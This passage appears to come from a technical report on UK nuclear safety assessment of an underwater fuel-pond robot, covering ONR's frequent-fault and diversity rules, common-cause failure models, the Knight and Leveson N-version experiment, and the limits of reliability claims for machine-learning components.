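If the first measure has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, a fault that occurs 10⁻⁴ times a year gives a sequence frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year, which is rare enough to leave out. A fault that occurs 10⁻² times a year gives 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷. The operator then has to show that the facility can withstand the fault even when the first measure has failed, which normally takes a second measure. The sequence frequency reaches the limit when the fault occurs 10⁻³ times a year, and that fault frequency is ONR's threshold.

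ONR expects operators to adopt the threshold as a general rule instead of repeating the calculation for every fault. It also warns them not to split a fault into several rarer ones to avoid the rule. For example, the pond robot's operator could not count collisions with each wall separately.

The second measure may have less internal redundancy than the first, but it should work on a different principle and, as far as is reasonably practicable, should not share power supplies, control systems or staff with the first. ONR distinguishes this from diversity within one measure. The controller's camera and collision sensor detect a wall in different ways but send their warnings to the same decision software, so they are diverse parts of one measure and would not satisfy the rule. The guard and the controller together would come much closer, although the operator would have to justify their shared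 power supply.

At two demands a year, the robot is at 2,000 times the frequency threshold. It is exempt from the rule only because the dose is low. ONR's 2023 guide states the rule without mentioning dose, but refers to the design basis guide, which limits the rule to faults with significant consequences.

The dose estimate therefore matters a great deal. ONR says an operator may need as much evidence to exclude a fault from design basis analysis as to include it, and tells inspectors to examine the assumptions in some detail. The calculation should generally assume that the exposed person stays at the point of greatest dose for the longest reasonable time. It may include the protection from a passive feature such as the bund only if the fault would leave that feature intact. Anderson's assumption that only the top 5 centimetres of water would escape deserves particular attention, because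 a crack lower down could release more.

The estimate for the public leaves less room for error than the one for workers. If a collision could give someone outside the site more than 1 mSv, the rule would apply even if no worker received 2 mSv.

### Does the robot's Class 3 label fit its claimed reliability?

Operators also grade safety functions and the equipment that provides them. A function's category depends on how much harm would follow if nothing provided it, and on how often it is likely to be needed. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. Redundancy and diversity do not affect the category, because they are features of the equipment.

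The category then helps to determine the equipment's class, and with it the standards for design and evidence. Class 1 is the most demanding. ONR associates each class with a range of reliability:

| Class | Role of the equipment | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of providing a Category A function | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | Significant contribution to a Category A function, or principal means of providing a Category B function | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ |
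| 3 | Any other contribution to a safety function | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² |

In *Argument A1.2*, Anderson puts collision avoidance in Category C and its equipment in Class 3, which is reasonable because the dose is low. But the claimed pfds, 10⁻⁴ for the guard and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the controller, are both in the range for Class 1. The guard's pfd is 100 times lower than the lowest that ONR associates with Class 3.

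The mismatch doesn't prove either figure wrong, because ONR describes the ranges as broad expectations and operators use different schemes. An operator may also build something better than its class requires. The guard's figure is reasonably defensible on those grounds, since the guard is simple and uses highly rated components. The controller's figure is harder to defend because it depends on how rigorously engineers would develop the controller, and Anderson says the standards used are suitable for Class 3. Development to those standards would normally support a claim of one failure in 10 to 100 demands, not three in 10,000.

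The operator could claim a lower reliability for the first measure. With a pfd of 10⁻², collisions would occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. If each did £200 of harm to a worker's health, as in the earlier calculation, and the disproportion factor were three, the operator could justify spending only £12 a year on a second measure. So below 2 mSv, one measure of ordinary Class 3 quality could be enough, and the operator is claiming more reliability than the safety case needs.

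### Between 2 and 20 mSv

Anderson and Dennis give two accounts of the measures needed at higher doses. Their 2023 paper says the same strategies apply between 2 and 20 mSv, while *Argument A1.2* says the controller may need a backup timer, the guard, or both.

A separate measure, which the 2026 draft calls Risk Indicator 6, is a more likely source of the difference than the frequent-fault rule. That rule does not explain it, because the Basic Safety Level for a frequent fault is 20 mSv. Risk Indicator 6 covers how often any single accident could give someone on the site a dose. Its lowest band is 2 to 20 mSv, so no band covers smaller doses. In that lowest band, ONR regards more than one accident in 10 years (0.1 a year) as unacceptable. Below one in 1,000 years (10⁻³ a year), inspectors should not press for improvements.

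The table below compares the robot with those two levels, assuming two demands a year and a dose of 2 to 20 mSv.

| Protection | Collisions a year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Unacceptable |
| One measure, pfd 10⁻¹ (weakest Class 3) | 0.2 | Unacceptable |
| One measure, pfd 10⁻² (best Class 3) | 0.02 | Between the two levels |
| Controller as claimed, pfd 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Below both levels |
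| Guard as claimed, pfd 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Below both levels |

If the claimed pfds are right, either method alone brings the risk below both levels, which supports the paper. If the controller is only as reliable as its class suggests, the risk is either unacceptable or in the middle band, where the operator has to justify not doing more. The warning in the safety case is therefore sensible for a controller that nobody has built.

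Anderson gives this warning only for the controller, perhaps because Anderson adds collisions and splashes. The controller's total of 1.2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year is just above the lower level, while the guard's total of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is below it. But the indicator applies to single accidents, so an operator need not add collisions to splashes.

The timer and the guard would also protect against different failures. The timer starts only when the camera or the collision sensor gives a warning, so it deals with slow or faulty decisions but does nothing if neither sensor detects the wall. The guard has its own whiskers, so it would work whether the decisions or the sensors failed. An operator could therefore choose the timer if only the software were in doubt, but would need the guard if the sensors were.

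At doses above 20 mSv, the collision would become a frequent fault within the design basis. The operator would then generally need two diverse measures, with the first built to Class 1 standards and tolerant of any single failure. Anderson does not consider doses that high.

### Are these rules part of ALARP or a minimum beneath it?

Some of ONR's guidance reads as though an operator must satisfy the engineering rules first and may consider cost only when deciding whether to go further. ONR expects a new facility at least to meet the Basic Safety Levels, and says that meeting probabilistic targets does not allow an operator to ignore the rules of design basis analysis. Such firmness makes sense because a cost-benefit calculation depends on probabilities of failure on demand that may be badly wrong, whereas a second, diverse measure can still protect people when the first is much less reliable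 than its designers thought.

ONR inspectors use the rules to help judge whether risks are ALARP, not as an absolute minimum, and they give priority to the overall balance of safety over compliance with each principle. The operator of an older facility that doesn't comply has to identify the gaps and justify them as ALARP. ONR also acknowledges that very cautious analysis can sometimes lead to a worse design than realistic analysis would. Unlike the statutory limits on radiation dose, which are a legal minimum, the frequent-fault rule is better understood as good practice, from which an operator may depart if it can show an equivalent result.

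The burden is still heavy, because an operator with one measure against a frequent, high-dose fault could not justify leaving out a second on cost alone. It might do better to change the hazard. For example, a fender on the robot might make a collision too gentle to crack the wall. If the fender was passive and would survive the impact, the operator could count it when estimating the dose, and a low enough dose would take the fault outside the rule.

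If a fault is outside the rule, the operator still has to reduce the risk to ALARP. ONR expects the safety case to consider such faults and apply relevant good practice to them. The low dose therefore removes the presumption in favour of two measures at the pond, but does not show that one is enough.

### What the 2026 draft would change

ONR is revising these rules. Its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) set a deadline of 18 September for comments on the draft. Inspectors continue to use the 2014 edition until ONR issues the final version, which is still due in December.

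The draft keeps the five levels of defence in depth, the three categories and classes, and the single failure criterion for the main systems that deliver the most important functions. It also keeps 10⁻⁷ a year as the typical limit for design basis sequences. The rule that frequent faults need two diverse systems is in ONR's guides, not in the draft's sections on fault analysis and safety systems, so it will continue unless ONR changes the guides too.

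The 2014 edition advises against claiming better than 10⁻⁵ where common cause failures are possible. In the draft, ONR replaces this figure with a statement that common cause failure limits reliability however many redundant channels there are, and that claims of high reliability are credible only with precautions such as diversity and segregation. An operator that cannot reach the required reliability for this reason should add independent measures. The change could allow more flexibility for a well-supported claim, but it would also give an inspector a reason to question a guard whose four channels are alike.

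The draft's principle on programmable systems applies directly to the controller. If an operator cannot demonstrate the reliability of one such system, it may use diverse systems, so that it has to demonstrate a lower reliability for each. Using different technologies is one way to keep an error in one system from appearing in the other. A guard without software would be a good example of a different technology.

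ONR would also raise the dose at which a fault becomes significant enough to identify, from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv for workers and from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv for people off the site. A collision giving a worker nearly 2 mSv would exceed the new threshold, so the operator would still have to analyse it.

### Rules in other industries

Other industries also have rules that can lead to a second measure, but they start from different conditions.

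In process plants such as refineries, the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 4 is the most demanding level, unlike in nuclear classes, where the lowest number is the most demanding. Under IEC 61511, equipment for a SIL 3 function must normally tolerate at least one hardware failure. The standard also discourages relying on a single SIL 4 function and recommends redesigning the process or spreading the protection over several layers instead. The case for a second measure therefore depends mainly on how much risk reduction the plant needs.

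For road vehicles, ISO 26262 allows two measures in place of one very demanding one. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. A designer may split an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet ASIL B, if they are sufficiently independent. This split, called decomposition, relaxes the rigour of development for each element but not the overall target for random hardware failures. An operator who found a Class 1 controller too hard to justify might similarly use two simpler measures.

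European and American rules for large aircraft depend more heavily on severity. A catastrophic failure, broadly one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. It also must not result from any single failure, however unlikely, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one exceptionally reliable component. The robot's collision would be far less severe.

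### When one measure can stand

The table below lists the conditions for a British nuclear site. To rely on one measure, an operator needs to satisfy every condition in the second column or make an equivalent case.

| Condition | One measure can stand | Two diverse measures are normally needed | The pond robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault frequency and dose without protection | The fault occurs no more than 10⁻³ times a year, or the dose is within 20 mSv on site and 1 mSv off site | The fault is more frequent and the dose exceeds either figure | Two demands a year, but under 2 mSv on site and none off site: one can stand |
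| Reliability needed | Within the cut-off for a single system, typically 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | Beyond the cut-off, with no practicable way to reduce the demands or the harm | No target beyond the cut-off: one can stand |
| Evidence for the pfd | Strong enough for the reliability needed | Too weak, and the operator cannot improve it | Enough for either method below 2 mSv if a Class 3 pfd will do; doubtful for the controller from 2 to 20 mSv |
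| ALARP | A second measure would be grossly disproportionate | A second measure is reasonably practicable | The worker's dose alone justifies very little spending, but the operator still has to make the argument |

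## How much a second measure adds when both can fail together

If the guard fails on one demand in 10,000 and the verified controller on three in 10,000, as Anderson claims, the simplest estimate of how often both fail is the product of the two figures:

pfd of the pair = 10⁻⁴ × (3 × 10⁻⁴) = 3 × 10⁻⁸

At two demands a year, the robot would collide about once in 17 million years. But the product rule holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one measure does not change the chance that the other fails.

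Suppose both measures rely on a single part that fails dangerously on one demand in 100,000. When it fails, neither measure works, so its pfd adds to the product:

pfd of the pair ≈ 10⁻⁵ + (3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is over 300 times worse than the product alone. The shared part causes 99.7% of the remaining collisions, so making the guard or the controller ten times more reliable would prevent almost none of them.

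Adding the controller would still prevent 90% of the collisions that the guard lets through, because the guard alone misses one demand in 10,000 and the pair would miss one in 100,000. With full independence, it would prevent 99.97%. In the earlier ALARP calculation, the ceiling for adding the controller to the guard would fall only from 12p a year to about 11p. Modest dependence therefore makes little difference to whether a second measure is worth its cost. It matters when the operator needs a very low pfd or has to state how safe the pair is.

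### Does the pair count as two systems or one?

If ONR regards the guard and the controller as one collision-avoidance system, the cut-off applies to the pair, and the lowest usual claim is 10⁻⁵. Because the pair includes novel software, an inspector might accept nothing below 10⁻⁴, which is what Anderson claims for the guard alone. The controller would then make the robot safer without improving the figure in the safety case.

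If ONR regards the guard and the controller as two systems, the cut-off applies to each, and the operator may multiply the two pfds to the extent that the systems are independent. But a claim of 3 × 10⁻⁸ would still be hard to defend. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that British assessors commonly limit the claim for any system to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the limit as an allowance for doubts that are never fully resolved, such as whether the safety requirements are right. Engineers would design the guard and the controller to meet the same requirements, so that doubt applies to the pair as well.

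### What the guard and the controller share

In Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.1.1.2*, Anderson describes the guard as independent of the control system "except for its power supply", but the two share more than that. ONR groups dependencies into four categories: functional (such as a common power source), spatial (such as a common location), inherent (such as a common operating principle) and those that arise from human error. The table applies these categories to the robot, with invented examples of failures.

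| Shared feature | Failure that at least one measure survives | Failure that could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The supply dies and the propellers stop | A short circuit feeds a motor directly, past the guard's relays and the motor controller |
| Propellers | One jams, so the controller cannot steer, but the guard can still cut the power | A motor keeps running because nothing can interrupt its supply |
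| Water | Sediment hides a wall from the camera, but the whiskers still touch it | A current carries the robot into the wall after the guard has cut the power, and is too strong for the controller to steer against |
| Designers | A programmer makes a mistake in one steering rule | Both teams use the same wrong figure for how far the robot travels before it stops |
| Maintainers | A technician leaves one whisker loose | A technician bolts on an instrument that blocks the collision sensor and sticks out beyond the whiskers |

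Losing the shared power supply puts the robot in its safe state, even though the supply looks like the most serious weakness. The danger is power that nobody can turn off. In *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, Anderson reasons that because removing power makes the motors safe, the robot does not need a second way of controlling them. That is true only if the robot can always remove the power. An operator could make removing it more certain by fitting relay contacts on both sides of each motor, so that one short circuit could not bypass them all.

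The controller and the guard also depend on water conditions in different ways. The controller has to detect an obstacle at a distance, while the guard needs the robot to be moving slowly enough to do little damage as it drifts to a stop. Cloudy water affects only detection, but a strong current affects both measures, and more sensors or relays would not help.

Human mistakes are harder to find because they do not appear on a wiring diagram. ONR suggests using different maintenance teams, and avoiding a common supplier for diverse equipment where reasonably practicable. It cites a generating site where poor inspection and maintenance allowed corrosion to spread through many safety systems. At the pond, one badly written procedure for cleaning the robot could affect both the whiskers and the collision sensor.

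### The beta factor

When engineers cannot list every shared cause, they often allow for them with a beta factor, written β. This is the fraction of an item's dangerous failures that also disable the other items. For two identical channels that each have a pfd of p:

pfd of the pair ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The second covers failures with a common cause, and adding channels does not reduce it.

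According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, many plants use a β of 1% to 5% when they choose proven devices and install them well. Poor engineering can make β much higher. Suppose each of the guard's four channels fails on one demand in 100 and β is 1%. Two channels would have a combined pfd of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and all four would have 10⁻⁴, the figure Anderson claims for the guard, so the third and fourth channels only halve the pfd. If β were 5%, the guard's pfd would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ even with four channels, and each channel would need a pfd of about 2 × 10⁻³ for the guard to reach Anderson's figure.

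Many dangerous failures stay hidden until somebody tests the device, so the chance of finding a device broken grows with the time since its last test. exida, a safety consultancy, gives a simplified formula for the average pfd of a pair:

average pfd = (λₙT)² ÷ 3 + λ꜀T ÷ 2

Here λₙ is the rate of dangerous failures that affect one device at a time, λ꜀ is the rate of those that affect both, and T is the time between tests. Testing twice as often divides the first term by four but only halves the second.

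An assessor could apply the same idea to the guard and the controller as whole measures. If 5% of the guard's failures also disabled the controller, the pair's pfd would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 160 times the product of their separate pfds. The 5% would be a guess, though. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors on operational experience and supplies a checklist for each type of equipment, but nobody has comparable experience of whiskers operating alongside a verified program.

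### Why separately written programs fail together

A program fails because somebody made a mistake in it, not because it wears out, and it normally fails again whenever the same conditions recur. In the 1970s and 1980s, advocates of N-version programming proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using a vote on the programs' outputs to choose the result. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that the programs would rarely fail on the same input.

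Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why writing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. They considered all the programs that competent programmers might write for a job and defined θ(x) as the fraction that fail on a particular demand x. Later authors call θ the difficulty of the demand.

For a program and a demand that are both chosen at random, the chance of failure is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now take two programs written separately. On a given demand x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither programmer's work influences the other's, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². The average over all demands is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore:

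chance that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product rule. Variance can't be negative, so separately written programs do at least as badly, on average, as the product rule predicts. They match it only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose 99% of demands never cause a failure and the other 1% each cause one program in 100 to fail. A single program then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Two programs both fail on a difficult demand with probability 0.01², so the pair's pfd is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁶. If their failures were independent overall, it would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. The pair's pfd is therefore 100 times higher than under independence, but 100 times lower than a single program's.

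If one program has failed, the demand was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the programmers never talked to each other or copied each other's work. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

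They also calculated the effect on voting systems, assuming a spread of difficulty that gave one program a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A majority vote among five programs reduced the pfd about 100-fold. Independent failures would have given a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the pfd below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. These figures depend on the spread, which they had to assume because they had almost no data on real programs.

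The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might be written. A particular pair could do better, and would never fail together if each program failed only on demands that the other handled. An operator who owns one pair cannot tell from the formula whether that pair is better than average.

Hardware can behave in the same way. In Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, the difficulty comes from changing operating conditions, which make components more likely to fail at some times than at others. In the exida formula, for example, both devices in a pair are most likely to have failed just before a test. Each device's average pfd is λₙT ÷ 2, and its square is (λₙT)² ÷ 4. The variance of the pfd over the test interval adds (λₙT)² ÷ 12, giving the formula's (λₙT)² ÷ 3.

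### Choosing measures with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered forced diversity, in which a project requires its teams to use different methods instead of merely keeping the teams apart. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the result becomes:

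chance that both fail = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if the demands that are difficult for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two are less likely to fail together than the product rule predicts.

For the robot, suppose both methods fail only on the same 1% of demands, perhaps those involving thin poles. On those demands the guard would fail 1% of the time and the controller 3%. The pair's pfd would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the product of their separate pfds. If instead the guard failed only against thin poles and the controller only against soft sludge that reflects little sound, they would never fail together. In the worst case, every demand that defeats the guard would also defeat the controller, and the pair's pfd would be 10⁻⁴, the same as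 the guard's alone.

The covariance is also zero if every demand is equally difficult for even one of the methods. The guard nearly meets this condition for relay failures. A worn relay is about as likely to stick whether the robot is approaching a wall or a fuel container, so these failures give no reason to expect the controller to fail too. But a gap between two of the guard's whiskers matters only for some obstacles, and some of those may also be hard for an ultrasonic sensor to detect. An operator who wants to multiply the pfds should therefore concentrate on the shapes and positions of obstacles in the pond.

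### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

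Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests. A program passed a test only if all 241 of its intermediate and final results were right.

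The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

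Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused one program to fail on 231 tests and another to fail on 37 of the same tests. The shared faults were not confined to one university, so a common teacher could not explain them.

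Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected strongly to Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as saying that the student programmers in the experiment had used a casual process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The critics also cited their own experiment, in which six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

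Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left little room for the programs to differ. A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own. According to Knight and Leveson, one of the critics took part in this study, which reached the same conclusion as theirs.

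Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, which their critics do not seem to have tested statistically. The criticism of the experiment's scale is stronger. The programs had no more than about 1,000 lines, and the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson themselves warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

They also found that extra versions improve reliability. Voting systems made from three of their programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 17 times better than a single program. Their published failure counts imply that the rate would have been roughly 0.000001, a 600-fold improvement, if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby add that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software had accumulated enormous experience by 2012, apparently without a critical failure where Airbus had used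 diversity. Such a record is encouraging, but it takes years to build up and is hard to turn into a pfd for a new system.

The guard and the controller differ much more than two Pascal programs do, so the tenfold excess in joint failures can't be used as an estimate for the robot. Still, several students misunderstood the geometry of the problem, and an engineer who misjudged the robot's path near a corner could make a similar error when placing whiskers or writing steering rules.

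Cost used to limit such experiments, because several programs cost several times as much as one. Language models have made code much cheaper, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Cheaper code does not make the implementations independent, however, and programs generated by one model may well share its mistakes.

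### When one measure may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that the two measures fail independently. It applies when one measure is so simple that it might have no design faults.

Littlewood worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and assessors required a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that its design is free of faults.

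Call the complex measure A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in the way that matters for safety, however many demands it meets. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If the true values of both probabilities are known, A's failure on this demand therefore says nothing about whether B is imperfect.

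The two probabilities can now be multiplied:

pfd of the pair ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

Difficult demands do not spoil this calculation, as they would if both terms were pfds. An assessor's beliefs about the two values can still be linked, however. For example, if A fails a test because somebody misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may begin to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes common to both:

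pfd of the pair ≤ C + (pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A's pfd and 10⁻² for B's probability of imperfection, which together give about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They chose 10⁻² cautiously, since nobody had much experience of estimating imperfection. C contributes 10⁻⁵, half of the total, so further work on A or B could never bring the total below that.

The bound has strict conditions. B must be perfect as a whole, including its sensors and the requirements behind it, so a valid proof is not enough if the specification is wrong. A single failure in final testing invalidates the claim. Very little machinery should connect A and B. The calculation also ignores hardware that breaks or wears out, although Littlewood and Rushby say it could be extended to include this.

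The verified controller is a poor candidate for B, because at most its decision rules might be perfect. The decision software has a formal proof, but the proof does not cover the collision sensor or show that the robot will turn in time. Anderson also gives the sensor a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and so accepts that it sometimes fails.

The guard is a better fit because it is simple. The main question is whether the whiskers can touch every kind of obstacle soon enough. If an assessor put the chance of a design fault at 10⁻², the controller's pfd at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and C at 10⁻⁵, the bound would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Relays can still wear out, so the assessor must also add the chance that worn hardware has disabled the guard when the controller fails. With Anderson's pfd for the guard, and assuming that wear is unrelated to the controller's failures, this adds only 3 × 10⁻⁸.

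The bound is less useful if the controller is weak. If the controller's pfd were 10⁻², the best that ONR normally associates with Class 3 equipment, the bound would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, slightly worse than Anderson's claim for the guard alone. The figure is this high because of the cautious assumption that a guard with any design fault fails whenever the controller does, not because the controller makes the robot less safe.

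Some assessors may be reluctant to call any device perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Littlewood and Rushby also describe an approach for assessors who can state only how confident they are. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. An operator who reported only the 10⁻⁸ would be hiding considerable doubt.

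### Arguing for independence without seeing a joint failure

To be 95% confident that a pfd is below p, an engineer needs roughly 3 ÷ p demands without a failure. The next table assumes that the operator builds a test tank that produces one realistic demand a minute, day and night.

| Claim to be tested | Pfd | Demands without failure | Time in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
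| Pair with one shared part | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7 months |
| Pair, if independent | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 190 years |

Littlewood and Rushby regard testing as practical down to about 10⁻⁴, provided the tests reproduce the mix of demands the system will meet in use. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliabilities, and they consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

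Practitioners therefore test each measure separately and support the combined claim by analysis. They look for parts, places and people that could affect both measures, remove the dependencies they can, and include an allowance such as β or C for the rest. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β from the equipment's design and operation. The result depends on how thorough the search was, and a checklist score is an expert judgement even when it is given as a percentage.

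For the robot, the operator could give the guard its own battery and have a different team calculate its stopping distance. Engineers could also deliberately make each shared part fail and check that the robot stops. After that work, 10⁻⁵ would be a reasonable claim for the pair if the evidence supported Anderson's figures for each method. A claim of 3 × 10⁻⁸ would depend almost entirely on assuming that nobody had missed anything.

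Testing can make two measures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how removing faults makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If engineers develop the guard and the controller in one tank, against the same walls and dummy fuel containers, they will find the faults in both that those objects reveal. They will not have tested either measure against a loose cable, which the pond may contain.

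## Diversity when the measures rely on machine learning

Engineers can search the guard and the verified controller for shared weaknesses because people designed both and recorded how they work. Engineers have no such record of how an image classifier recognises a wall. They collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Without that record, it is hard to say how often such a component will fail, and harder to say whether another measure will fail at the same time.

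### Why a learned component supports only a modest claim

ONR commissioned two reports on AI from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the difficulty begins with the specification. Engineers normally check a system against a specification of what it should do for every input. For a classifier, the requirement may be only that it recognise walls, and the training pictures then determine what counts as a wall. If an engineer could write a complete rule for recognising walls, ordinary software could apply it and the robot would not need a classifier.

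Testing also reveals less about a classifier than about conventional software. Engineers test conventional software mainly at the limits of each input range, because the code shows that the program behaves predictably between them. A classifier may recognise a wall in two pictures and miss it in a third that looks almost the same to a person, so one correct answer is weak evidence about similar pictures. Somebody also usually has to label every test picture by hand.

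Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional technology. Testing can still support some numerical claims. By the rule used earlier for testing, 300 realistic demands without a miss would support a pfd of 10⁻² with 95% confidence, and 30 would support 10⁻¹. ONR expects a pfd in that range from Class 3 equipment. These results apply only if the test pictures resemble what the robot will meet, in the same proportions, so they no longer apply if the water becomes cloudier or the lamp fades. Engineers also have to repeat the tests after any retraining, since a change meant to correct one error can alter the classifier's output for unrelated pictures.

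### A conventional sensor beside the classifier

Anderson and Dennis avoid relying on such a claim in the robot's one-out-of-two vote, where only the collision sensor carries the safety claim. *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.2* describes the classifier as "unclaimed support". Its practical value depends on how it performs when the sensor has already failed:

chance that both miss = sensor's pfd × chance that the classifier misses when the sensor has missed

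The table uses Anderson's pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the sensor and three invented figures for the classifier.

| Classifier's miss rate when the sensor has missed | Actual pfd of the pair | Pfd in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The classifier might therefore prevent nine out of ten collisions that the sensor would allow, without changing the claimed figure. To claim the improvement, the operator would have to know how well the classifier recognises the obstacles that the sensor misses. If the sensor misses one in 10,000, collecting 30 such cases would take about 300,000 demands. Engineers could instead test the classifier on objects that return a weak echo, such as soft sludge, but they would learn only about the objects they had thought of.

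The benefit also depends on how the robot combines the two signals. If it turned away only when both devices detected an obstacle, a classifier that missed one wall in ten would make the pair miss at least one in ten, 1,000 times as many as the sensor alone. The one-out-of-two vote avoids this because either device can make the robot turn away, so the operator can leave the classifier out of the pair's claimed pfd.

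The classifier can still matter to the wider ALARP argument. The robot already carries it for other work, so letting it trigger a turn costs little. Operators who disconnected it would struggle to answer ONR's question about why they should not do more.

Few AI components have a conventional partner of this kind. Adelard points out that if conventional equipment could do the AI's job, the operator would normally use it instead. The robot is an exception because detecting that something is in the way is easier than recognising what it is. An operator should look for similar differences in other applications, since a safety function is often simpler than the task that made AI attractive.

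### A simple guard around the model

The robot's guard works whether or not the classifier has recognised the obstacle. Suppose learned software steered the robot and drove it at an obstacle ten times a year. If the guard's probability of failure on demand were 10⁻³, the robot would collide 0.01 times a year, or once in a century. The steering software would affect the collision rate only through the number of demands it placed on the guard.

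That number is much easier to establish than a low pfd for the software. The operator could log each time the guard acted and have a fair estimate of the demand rate within a year or two. Engineers could get the guard's pfd by analysing and testing its switches and relays. Neither figure requires a detailed understanding of the learned software, although a change in the water or a retrained model could alter the demand rate.

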